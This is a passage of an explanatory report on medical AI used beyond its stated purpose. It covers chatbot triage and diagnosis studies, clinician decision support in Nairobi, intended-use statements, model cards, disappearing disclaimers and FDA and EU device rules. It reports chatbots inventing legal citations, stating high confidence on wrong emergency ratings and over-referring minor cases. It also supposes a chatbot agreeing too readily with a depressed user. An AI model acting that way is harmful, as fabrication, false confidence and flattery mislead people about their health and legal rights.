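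To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information the model needed, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which steered the model towards a narrow answer. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

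Participants also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions on participants' final lists, 38.7% were correct, so participants would have done almost as well by picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that the chatbot "seemed pretty confident". A doctor could have ruled out some of the wrong suggestions with a question or an examination.

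The participants were not ill, which could have affected the result in either direction. Someone with a real headache can answer questions that the script doesn't cover and has more reason to persist, but may also be too frightened or unwell to type a clear description. The age of the models is a bigger limitation. All three date from the spring of 2024, and newer ones are considerably more capable. Newer models may also be better at drawing out symptoms that users leave out, but it is less clear that a more knowledgeable model would help people choose among its suggestions. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current models with human users, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

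### Advice on when to see a doctor

Seven weeks after ChatGPT Health launched, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. In 52% of its responses to emergencies, the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department, an error known as under-triage.

The team wrote 60 case descriptions, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 messages, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four options: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

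Only four of the 60 descriptions were clear emergencies, and they covered only asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another test with stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta, the chatbot made no such error in 128 responses. The 52% figure therefore comes from two illnesses whose danger depends partly on how they develop, and is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

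ChatGPT Health was too cautious about minor problems. In 83 of 128 responses to cases that people could have monitored at home, it recommended more care than necessary, usually a routine appointment and never the emergency department. In borderline cases, 13.3% of its recommendations shifted when friends or family had made reassuring remarks, compared with 3.3% without such remarks. The doctors still considered nearly all of the shifted answers acceptable. The test showed no significant effect of race or sex, but it was too small to rule out a difference that would matter to patients.

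In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues suspected that the exam-like instructions explained part of the result. The original prompt required the chatbot to choose a letter, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. The researchers ran one version of each of the 60 descriptions through six newer general-purpose models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original instructions, the models under-triaged the four emergencies 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. When they kept the rewritten messages but asked for a single letter, it fell to 21%.

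The 50% figure overstates the problem. Every free-form answer counted as an error recommended same-day care, and the four-step scale had no option for this between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours". For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. A physician who reviewed a sample of 23 answers rated 20 as safe. The physician also disagreed with the original study's classification of the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, as needing to go to an emergency department immediately.

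This replication doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the underlying type of model, not the product. The model also generated a new answer for each format, so some of the difference may reflect a real change in its advice. But a failure rate that varies between 17% and 50% with the format of the question is a poor basis for condemning or approving a chatbot.

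The free answers also relied heavily on the patient. About 60% made the advice conditional on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked a question. A nurse on a telephone line would work the same way, but a test that stops after one message can't give the model credit for it. Bean and colleagues also saw people struggle with their part of this exchange. "Go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" depends on the patient owning a ketone meter and reading to the end of the message. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients on urgency, cites an older survey in which 36% of US adults had basic or below-basic health literacy. It also describes an answer to a dizzy user in which the one necessary step, a clarifying question, came at the end.

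More recent models still make errors in tests, but at lower rates, which vary widely between products. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports results for patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of its 150 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. Among the 50 high-risk responses from each model, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%.

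OpenAI reports much better results. When reporters asked about a lawsuit over ChatGPT's medical advice, Ashley Alexander, who runs the company's health products, said the latest GPT-5 models correctly recommend immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoid unnecessary referrals equally often, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, since "high-risk" is a broader category than "emergency" and OpenAI used its own evaluations. Even with a 1% failure rate, if one in a thousand of the 300 million weekly users described an emergency, ChatGPT would fail to tell 3,000 people a week to seek immediate care.

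### Children's heart tracings

Sometimes the model lacks the necessary skill, and even a more skilled user would not get better results. In *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy*, Saraç, Paydaş and colleagues (2026), doctors at a university hospital in Konya, Turkey, tested the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), Microsoft Copilot and Gemini 3 on scanned electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, from 264 patients under 18. They asked each chatbot for a diagnosis and whether the finding was clinically significant. Three children's heart specialists, each with at least 20 years of experience, supplied the correct answers without seeing the chatbots' output.

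| | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal tracings it flagged, of 144 | 69 | 84 | 115 |
| Normal tracings it wrongly flagged, of 120 | 28 | 58 | 76 |
| Urgent tracings it missed, of 22 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Correct overall | 61.0% | 55.3% | 60.2% |

Calling every tracing abnormal would have been correct 54.5% of the time, almost as often as Copilot was. The AUCs were 0.62 for ChatGPT, 0.55 for Copilot and 0.58 for Gemini, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Gemini caught every urgent case, but only because it flagged 191 of the 264 tracings, so a parent who uploaded a tracing would learn very little from its warning.

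The specialists also had clinical information that the chatbots lacked, and each chatbot had only one attempt per tracing, but these disadvantages are unlikely to explain results this poor. Lunit's chest X-ray program did much better on the Freiburg children, with an AUC of 0.94. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a specialised tool used slightly outside its label can be a much better choice than a general model that will comment on any image. A chatbot's wrong reading of an ECG can be as well written as a correct one, so fluent answers don't reveal this difference.

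### Clinicians who use general-purpose models

The best evidence that a general-purpose model can improve ordinary medical care involves GPT-4o, one of the models that members of the public had used with little success. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, used it to build a tool called AI Consult. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who treat everything from infections to chronic disease after three years of academic training and a one-year internship.

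AI Consult checks the patient's record whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or prescription. A green mark means it found no problem, and a yellow one comes with advice the clinician can ignore. A red alert opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician still makes every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had a tool called AI Consult with clinicians who didn't, over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors looked for errors in the visit records. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They avoided roughly one diagnostic error in every 18 visits, which implies that about a third of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error. A clinic that makes fewer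 errors to begin with would probably gain less.

The evidence that patients recovered better is weaker. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, and chance could explain the difference. The doctors who looked for errors had only the written records. AI Consult prompts clinicians to record missing details, so some of the improvement they found may reflect better notes more than better care. Staff from both Penda and OpenAI co-wrote the study, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

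This use was hardly off-label, given OpenAI's involvement and approval from Kenya's health ministry, but it shows how much work can go into adapting a general model to one job. An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then made the checks automatic, added Kenyan guidelines to the model's instructions and adjusted how serious a problem had to be to trigger a red alert. During testing, dismissing one alert could trigger another before the clinician had finished typing, and the pointless pop-ups kept recurring until engineers fixed the problem. The benefit grew after Penda began encouraging staff to use the tool.

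Penda's clinicians had several advantages over the participants in Britain. They knew which symptoms to ask about and could measure a temperature or order a blood test. The software sent the record to the model, so they didn't have to compose a question. The model returned a short comment on a decision they had already started to make, which they could compare with their own judgement. Penda also monitored the tool, and had audited 100 cases from the earlier version before expanding it. The two studies measured different things, so nobody can say how much each advantage contributed. But the same model was useful in Nairobi, so an unsuitable model can't fully explain the British result.

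*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomly assigned 68 medical students to work through written cases with or without a language model. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Trained users don't always benefit this much. These students had little experience of such diseases, so the model could help them a lot, and the cases supplied the relevant facts, so nobody had to question a patient. All but three of the students had used language models before, which may also have helped.

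Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. They also cite evidence that radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it. A professional supervising a model can correct its mistakes, but can also reject its correct answers and trust wrong ones.

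### Therapy and legal advice

Some people also use chatbots as therapists, a role that requires recognising when someone is in immediate danger. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested this with written cases that contained all the facts needed to judge the urgency. The chatbots rated 23 emergencies as less urgent than they were. They gave a confidence rating with nearly every answer, and 95.6% of the 1,665 ratings were "high", including those for all 23 errors, so a user couldn't have used the rating to spot a mistake.

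Ramaswamy and colleagues found a related fault in ChatGPT Health, which can show a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. For a 27-year-old man with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, but in none when it also included normal blood results, which were irrelevant to the danger he was in. Across 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four.

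Both tests used single messages, whereas therapy takes place over weeks or months. Recognising emergencies is necessary for a chatbot used in therapy but far from sufficient, because it might still handle a long relationship badly, for example by agreeing too readily with a depressed person's view of their life.

The best-known failure in legal work involved professional users. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked the chatbot whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. He could have found the error in a legal database within minutes. A tenant who asks a chatbot how to fight an eviction may not have access to such a database, and may not know that the date on a notice or a clause in the lease decides the case. Like the participants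 in Britain, the tenant may then leave out the fact that matters and be unable to judge the reply.

### Why a high exam score does not validate a use

Medical licensing exams test knowledge that a model needs to recognise illnesses, such as the symptoms of meningitis. But they show only how a model performs when an expert has selected the relevant facts, written them clearly and supplied possible answers. Companies and researchers have nevertheless often cited exam results as evidence that a model is ready to help patients.

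Selecting the facts is a large part of a doctor's skill. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the doctor reached the diagnosis that colleagues eventually accepted after only reading the referral letter and talking to the patient. In an exam question, someone has already selected the facts for the model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that this was also true of the ChatGPT Health test, whose imaginary patients reported exact durations and counted their inhaler doses. Half of the descriptions included measurements such as laboratory results or vital signs, which most people at home don't have. ChatGPT Health chose the right level of urgency in 77.9% of clear cases with such measurements and 54.6% of those without them.

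Across models and scenarios, Bean and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's exam scores and how well people did when using it. They tested the models on 236 medical exam questions from the MedQA collection that covered the same conditions as their scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the human pass mark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario, but fewer than 20% of the people who used it got that scenario right.

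Simulated patients, played by a second language model, were a poor substitute for the human participants. The chatbots did better with them than with people, and the results only weakly matched the human ones. The simulated patients also varied much less than real people. This is inconvenient for developers, because simulated patients are cheap and available in unlimited numbers.

Other research on chatbots for patients also mostly leaves out the patients. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Anil, Maramba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of chatbots that provide health information. All of them tested ChatGPT, using GPT-4 or earlier versions, and 13 relied on panels of typically two to five experts to judge the answers. Experts can judge whether an answer is correct, but their ratings don't show whether a patient would understand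 it or follow its advice.

HealthBench, which OpenAI uses to evaluate its health products, comes closer to ordinary use. It scores free-form answers against criteria that physicians wrote, including clarity and appropriate advice to seek care. But it scores only what the chatbot writes, so it would miss the second loss in the British experiment, which happened after the chatbot had written something correct.

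Bean and colleagues recommend that developers test chatbots with a varied group of human users before releasing them for health care. Their experiment used healthy volunteers and invented illnesses, so it put no patient at risk, and its cost must have been small for a company with 300 million people asking about health each week. The main difficulty is that developers would have to keep repeating the test. When the results appeared in February 2026, the models tested were almost two years old. Before each major release, a developer could run the same scenarios with new volunteers and publish how often people chose the right course of action with the new model, the old one and a web search.

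## Whether intended-use statements and disclaimers change what users do

Makers usually try to limit untested uses of their products through written statements. In medicine, they do this mainly with an intended-use statement, which says what the product is for. Many makers also add disclaimers that warn against particular uses or against relying on the output.

An intended-use statement or disclaimer changes what users do only if it includes the relevant limit and users see it, understand it and act on it. Suppose a company has tested its X-ray program only on patients aged 14 and over, and a doctor on a night shift opens the film of a six-year-old. The company must have stated the age limit, and the doctor must have seen it, which is unlikely if it is deep in a manual that only the purchasing department has opened. The doctor must also understand the limit, including whether the company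 found problems in younger children or never checked. Then the doctor has to act on it, perhaps with nobody else to ask.

Researchers have counted what makers write. They know much less about who reads it, and very little about whether readers then behave differently.

### What makers leave out

European law requires makers of medical AI products to state their intended purpose, but the legal definition doesn't list what the statement must contain. Van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues therefore took six items from international standards and checked how many of them makers include (*How AI should be used in radiology*, 2024). They asked the 87 companies with products on AIforRadiology.com, a public database of radiology AI certified for the EU, to send or confirm their statements, and by September 2022 they had 139 to analyse. Three researchers each scored the same 30 statements, agreed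 on what counted, and divided up the rest.

| Item | Statements that included it, of 139 |
|---|---|
| How the software works and how to use its output | 116 (83%) |
| Part of the body | 115 (83%) |
| Medical condition | 89 (64%) |
| Intended user | 81 (58%) |
| Patients | 29 (21%) |
| Setting | 24 (17%) |

Only seven statements included all six items, and 78 included three or fewer. One maker described its product only as AI software for prioritising X-rays and emphasising abnormalities. A doctor could use it on an X-ray of a baby's chest or a pensioner's ankle, and both uses would fit the statement.

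Makers most often left out the patients and the setting, two of the limits that users are most likely to cross. The gap is a particular problem for triage software, where 17 of the 18 products had statements that named the condition and the user, but only two named the patients and three the setting. A hospital concerned about the American College of Radiology's warning on triage tools and children could not have learned from the other 16 statements which patients the product was intended for.

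Newer law has only partly improved intended-use statements. Of the 139 products, 32 held certificates under the EU's current Medical Device Regulation and 107 under the directive it replaced in 2021. Makers named the patients for 31% of products under the new law and 18% under the old one, and they named the user for 72% and 54%, respectively. But they named the medical condition for only 53% of products under the new law, compared with 67% under the old one.

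The true figures may be worse. Companies did not reply about 46 products, and those companies may also have taken less care with their statements. The scoring was also generous. The researchers' example of a statement that names its patients mentions only women who have screening mammograms, without an age. But some makers may have put the missing details in a manual that the researchers didn't see. No later similar count seems to exist.

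An intended-use statement can be complete and still be confusing. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found disclaimers in 56 statements, and in 13 of them the disclaimer conflicted with the maker's claims about the product's abilities. One chest X-ray program lists suspected findings and marks where they are. Its maker states that the program isn't a diagnostic device or a source of medical advice, and that doctors shouldn't use it to help decide on a patient's care. It is hard to think of any use a doctor could make of the list that this disclaimer permits. If nearly every practical use is off-label, a careful reader can't tell dangerous uses from ordinary ones, and the disclaimer probably protects the maker more than it helps the doctor.

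The MHRA has called vague statements of purpose a "common issue" and published advice on how to write better ones.

### Getting the statement to the people who need it

Makers of medical AI certified in Europe rarely publish their intended-use statements, so the researchers had to ask the companies for them. A radiologist who wants to check a product's limits may have to search the hospital's paperwork or write to the company.

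The United States tried to solve this problem for predictive tools supplied with certified patient-record software. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, which 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians had in a 2021 survey cited in the Federal Register (2025). Many of these systems include predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts. From January 2025, a rule known as HTI-1 required companies that supplied such tools with certified software to show users 31 facts about each one. These included the intended use, the intended patients and the "cautioned out-of-scope use", meaning the tasks, situations and populations for which the developer advised against the tool. They also included who had paid for the tool, its training data and how well it performed.

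The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the resulting "model card" to a nutrition label. The comparison fits well because both have a standard form and come with the product, and people in a hurry mostly don't read them.

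In December 2025, ONC proposed a second rule, HTI-5, that would remove the requirement after just under two years. Developers had told the office that parts of the decision-support requirements were costly and of doubtful value. For example, they had to support predictive tools that used any item in a standard set of patient data, including the type of a patient's phone number. ONC also noted that the government had revoked the two executive orders on AI and equity that ONC had cited when it adopted the earlier rule.

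The original proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, according to Healthcare Dive. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final version removes 14 and revises seven. ONC kept many of the criteria it had planned to remove, but it still dropped the model card requirements. Developers no longer have to display model card information, keep it up to date or manage the tools' risks as a condition of certification, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026 and the change takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress.

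ONC's main reason for the final rule was that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The office also argued that compliance costs discouraged investment and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. In the rule itself, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC writes that developers will have more time for what doctors and hospitals need.

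The first reason is believable. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert has a patient to examine, and a page about the tool's training data won't help with that. But Nonalgorithmic argues that the main readers were the hospital staff who needed the cards to choose tools, buy them and check their safety, and some of the public comments on the proposal made the same point. A large majority of the comments opposed removing the requirement. Many of the tools also fall outside the FDA's review, which leaves only the discrimination rule, and that rule has a different purpose.

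Both arguments could be right. If a hospital committee reads a card once and decides not to use the tool on pregnant women, the card has worked even if no doctor on the ward opens it. How often clinicians open cards doesn't measure this effect. A better test would have been to ask hospitals whether a card had ever changed a purchase or a local rule, but there seems to be no published count of that.

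Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises, and again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large hospital network can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power and may not have anyone who knows what to ask for.

Developers of open models, which anyone can download and adapt, also publish model cards, mostly voluntarily. The usual template on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing such models, includes a field for "out-of-scope use". Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 32,111 cards on the site. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and most often left the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact empty. The study analysed whole sections, so it doesn't show how often developers complete the out-of-scope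 field, but their neglect of limitations suggests they may often skip that field too.

The same team then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none. Downloads of those models rose somewhat afterwards. A good card may therefore attract users, but the experiment didn't measure whether those users stayed within the limits the card stated.

### Whether readers understand and comply

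People sometimes misunderstand or disregard written limits on a tool's use. The FDA had to write to health care providers to explain what stroke triage software was for, and the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis cited the COMPAS assessment despite a warning in the same report.

Two cases can't show how common this is, and surveys so far have mostly asked about opinions. *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* asked 42 people to rate a proposed rule that health professionals should use AI only for its designed purpose. Twenty-eight called it essential, eight important and one unimportant. More people gave the top rating to the rules that professionals should use AI only within their own competence (34) and that hospitals should withdraw a tool if they suspect it poses a risk of harm that can't be reduced (38).

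These answers are weak evidence of how people behave. Only 13 of the 42 respondents were health professionals, and 19 took part as patients. The researchers recruited them through social media and existing networks of people interested in healthcare AI, and asked what the rules should be, not what anyone did at work. A doctor can sincerely support the rule and still break it on a busy night, or break it unknowingly because the statement doesn't mention children. One respondent expected less experienced staff to use AI for decisions beyond their competence and to be unaware of its limitations.

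Safety reports give more direct evidence of how people use these tools. Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analysed 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning, from 2015 to October 2021. Faults in the device accounted for 93% of the reports, and most of the problems began with the data that went into the device. Problems in how people used the device accounted for the other 7%, or about 19 reports, but were about four times as likely to involve harm to a patient. By those figures, roughly half of the use reports and one in eight of the others involved harm.

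Misuse may account for more than 7% of the trouble with medical AI, because manufacturers, who have to report to the FDA, find out about a broken device more easily than about a doctor who relied on it too heavily. Use problems may also come to light mainly when somebody gets hurt, which would exaggerate the difference in harm. "Use problem" is also a different category from off-label use, since a user can make a mistake while following the stated purpose, and an off-label use that goes well produces no report.

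Drugs offer a more direct test because prescriptions leave a record. Cisapride, a heartburn medicine, could cause fatal heart rhythms in people who had certain illnesses or took certain other drugs. In 1998 the FDA strengthened the warnings on the label, and health professionals received letters about the danger. *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride* (Smalley, Shatin and colleagues, 2000) compared the year before with the year after at three sites. The share of users for whom the drug was contraindicated fell from 60% to 58% at one site, from 30% to 28% at another and from 26% to 24% at the third.

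The cisapride warning was complete, official and about a risk of death. The FDA and the manufacturer worked to get it to doctors, who had years of training in how to read drug labels. Most AI disclaimers are weaker in all these respects, so they are unlikely to work much better. The comparison is imperfect because doctors had to remember the warning while writing a prescription, whereas software can show one at the moment of use.

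Nobody seems to have published a count of how often clinicians use AI tools outside their stated purpose, with or without a clear statement in front of them. A hospital could produce one fairly cheaply by checking the ages of all patients whose films went through an adult X-ray program in a month, telling staff about the age limit, and checking again a month later. If the share of children didn't change, the hospital would know that telling staff was not enough.

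Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The public knows this only because the programme kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued to get them.

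### Chatbot terms and the disappearing disclaimer

The companies behind the main chatbots also set written limits on use. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit using its services to give tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 mainly places duties on businesses. Those that use its models to advise consumers on health or law must have a qualified professional review the advice first and must disclose that AI was involved. In its 2023 terms for generative AI services, Google tells users not to rely on the services for medical, mental-health, legal or financial advice.

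Taken literally, OpenAI's rule seems to exclude much of what people ask. Someone who describes their own symptoms and asks what to do wants tailored advice, and usually no doctor is involved. Yet the company promotes ChatGPT for health questions. A user who knew both facts could reasonably conclude that the company doesn't expect people to follow the rule literally. The conflict resembles the one in the chest X-ray program's statement, but it affects far more people.

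Most users will not know about a restriction on use that appears only in the terms of service. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 98% missed a clause requiring them to hand over their first-born child as payment. A disclaimer about medical advice in an AI system's terms is unlikely to get more attention.

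A disclaimer inside the chatbot's answer avoids this problem, since the user is already reading. But these disclaimers have nearly disappeared, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues. They asked successive generations of language models 500 medical questions and had models that can interpret images comment on 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs. They then searched the answers for disclaimers, counting only those that acknowledged in some way that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice. Encouraging the person to see a doctor was not enough.

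The share of answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 models to 0.97% for the 2025 models. For images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

The figures don't show that chatbots became more dangerous. Their medical answers improved over the same years, and a model that drops the standard disclaimer but tells a patient which symptoms need an ambulance may have become more useful. Developers may also have found that users disliked seeing the disclaimer repeatedly. But without it, users can no longer tell from the answer that the company's terms might not permit medical use.

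Sharma and colleagues recommend that developers include a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapt it to the severity of the case and the kind of question. Adapting the disclaimer is the more promising part, because people soon stop noticing a sentence that never changes. It is also harder, since the model has to identify which cases are severe. ChatGPT Health already has one adaptive message, the suicide crisis banner, which proved unreliable in tests by Ramaswamy and colleagues. If a warning appears only in cases the model classifies as serious, it will be missing when the model misclassifies a serious case as harmless, which is when the user needs it most.

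Even people who read a disclaimer may not benefit from it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested this in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* They gave 400 people difficult reasoning questions from a law-school entrance exam and asked them to estimate quantities from images. Participants first answered alone, then saw a language model's advice and could change their answer. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer about relying on it, some with the uncertain parts highlighted, and some without a direct answer. These measures made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but generally didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad.

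For health questions, a disclaimer that makes everyone a little more sceptical could do more harm than good. It may stop someone with a brain haemorrhage from following advice to lie down in a dark room, but it may also stop someone else from following correct advice to call an ambulance. Bean and colleagues found that people already failed to pass on many of the correct conditions a chatbot had mentioned, and more general distrust would not solve that problem. Exam questions are very different from questions about chest pain, though, so a similar experiment with medical scenarios would be more informative. It could reuse the ten scenarios from the British study and show half of the participants a disclaimer.

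### What a statement does when users ignore it

The evidence that intended-use statements restrain users is weak, but the statements also affect makers, long before any doctor sees them. In Europe, the clinical evidence a maker has to supply for certification depends on the intended use it states. A company that limits its program to patients aged 14 and over has to show that the program works for them. If it wants to sell to children's hospitals, it has to change the statement and find evidence for children.

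For the same reason, the omissions van Leeuwen and colleagues found matter even if no radiologist reads the statements. If the maker hasn't said who the patients are, the certifying body has no clear basis for asking whether the test data included the right ones. A vague statement also lets the maker sell to more customers without doing more tests.

A statement also helps settle who is responsible for a bad result. If a tool fails because of a patient's age, the blame is more likely to fall on the hospital if the statement set a clear age limit, and on the maker if it never mentioned age. Makers can exploit this by writing a narrow statement for the regulator while their sales staff describe broader uses. Medical device law forbids such mismatches, but they occur. Van Leeuwen and colleagues cite a study in which companies marketed 13% of the products as AI or machine learning, although the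 FDA clearance mentioned neither.

A hospital needs to know what performance the maker promised before it can tell that a tool falls short. The University of Michigan's result for Epic's sepsis model was alarming partly because Epic had reported a much better one. From 28 December, US hospitals will have to get such figures for many of their predictive tools through their own contracts. A hospital that doesn't ask for them could still test the tool on its own patients, but it would have no agreed figure to hold the vendor to.

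## How regulators use the stated purpose to draw a boundary

A maker's statement of purpose matters most before anyone uses the product. In the United States, the EU and the UK, the statement largely determines whether software counts as a medical device, how strictly the regulator controls it and what the maker has to prove.

### What depends on the stated purpose

In the United States, AI is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The FDA doesn't usually regulate AI for scheduling, billing or general wellness. European and British law also start from the maker's intention. Two programs with identical code can therefore have a different legal status if one company sells its program as a sleep diary and the other claims that its program detects sleep apnoea.

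Once a product is a device, its purpose also affects its risk class. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs to class IIa or higher, so an outside body has to check it. If a wrong decision could kill the patient, the software belongs to class III, the strictest class.

The evidence a maker needs also depends on the stated purpose. For triage software, such as the stroke programs in the FDA's 2022 letter, the FDA usually accepts a test that compares the program's results with known answers, without a radiologist involved. For software that helps radiologists make a diagnosis, it usually expects a study of how well they read scans with and without the software. A company can therefore sell the same algorithm on less evidence by calling it triage software. The lower requirement is reasonable if hospitals use the software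 only for triage, but the FDA wrote its letter because it had reason to doubt that they did.

The weakness of this system is that a maker can state a narrow purpose for a product that does more. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), Brain Products complained that its competitor BioSemi was selling equipment for recording brain activity without certifying it as a medical device. BioSemi said it didn't intend the equipment for medical use. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that equipment for investigating a bodily process is a medical device only if the maker intends a medical purpose. Without that limit, heart-rate monitors for joggers would need medical certificates. But the ruling also means that a product's capabilities alone don't bring it under device law.

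Companies plan their products around this boundary. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that uses customers' data to give them personal wellness recommendations. The company said the feature didn't need FDA review before going on sale. The law treats wellness and medicine very differently, though someone who reads that a late dinner raised their glucose may not care which one this is.

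### When a maker's denial is not enough

In the US, the FDA can look beyond a maker's stated purpose for a product. Under the federal regulation 21 CFR 801.4, intended use means the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from advertising, what sales staff say, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. Those circumstances include the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises.

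Since 2021 the regulation has included an exception for devices that the FDA has already authorised for one use. The agency won't conclude that the company intends another use solely because the company knows that health care providers use the device that way. For example, if an X-ray company learns that doctors are running its adult program on children, that knowledge alone doesn't make imaging children an intended use. The exception protects ordinary off-label use by doctors, but it doesn't clearly help the maker of a consumer chatbot, because the FDA hasn't authorised the chatbot for any use and most of its users aren't health care providers.

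Congress exempted some software from medical device law in 2016. The exemption covers software that gives recommendations to health care professionals, works from ordinary medical information instead of images or signals such as an ECG, and lets them independently review the reasons for a recommendation. A program that suggests a drug to a doctor and shows the guideline behind the suggestion could qualify, but it wouldn't if it advised patients directly.

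In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on this exemption. The 2022 version had treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device, because the FDA reasoned that doctors are more likely to follow a recommendation when they see only one option. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. This removes an incentive to pad a correct answer with poor alternatives, but it also relies more on the doctor's ability to check the software's reasons. That is difficult with a language model, because even a well-written explanation may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

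These rules support a fairly strong argument that some health chatbots are already medical devices. OpenAI's statement that its health product isn't for diagnosis or treatment is only one piece of evidence about the company's intent. The FDA could also consider how OpenAI designs and promotes the product, and OpenAI's own counts of how many people ask about health. Telling a person with chest pain what might be wrong and how soon to get help looks like diagnosis, and the exemption for software used by health professionals doesn't cover it.

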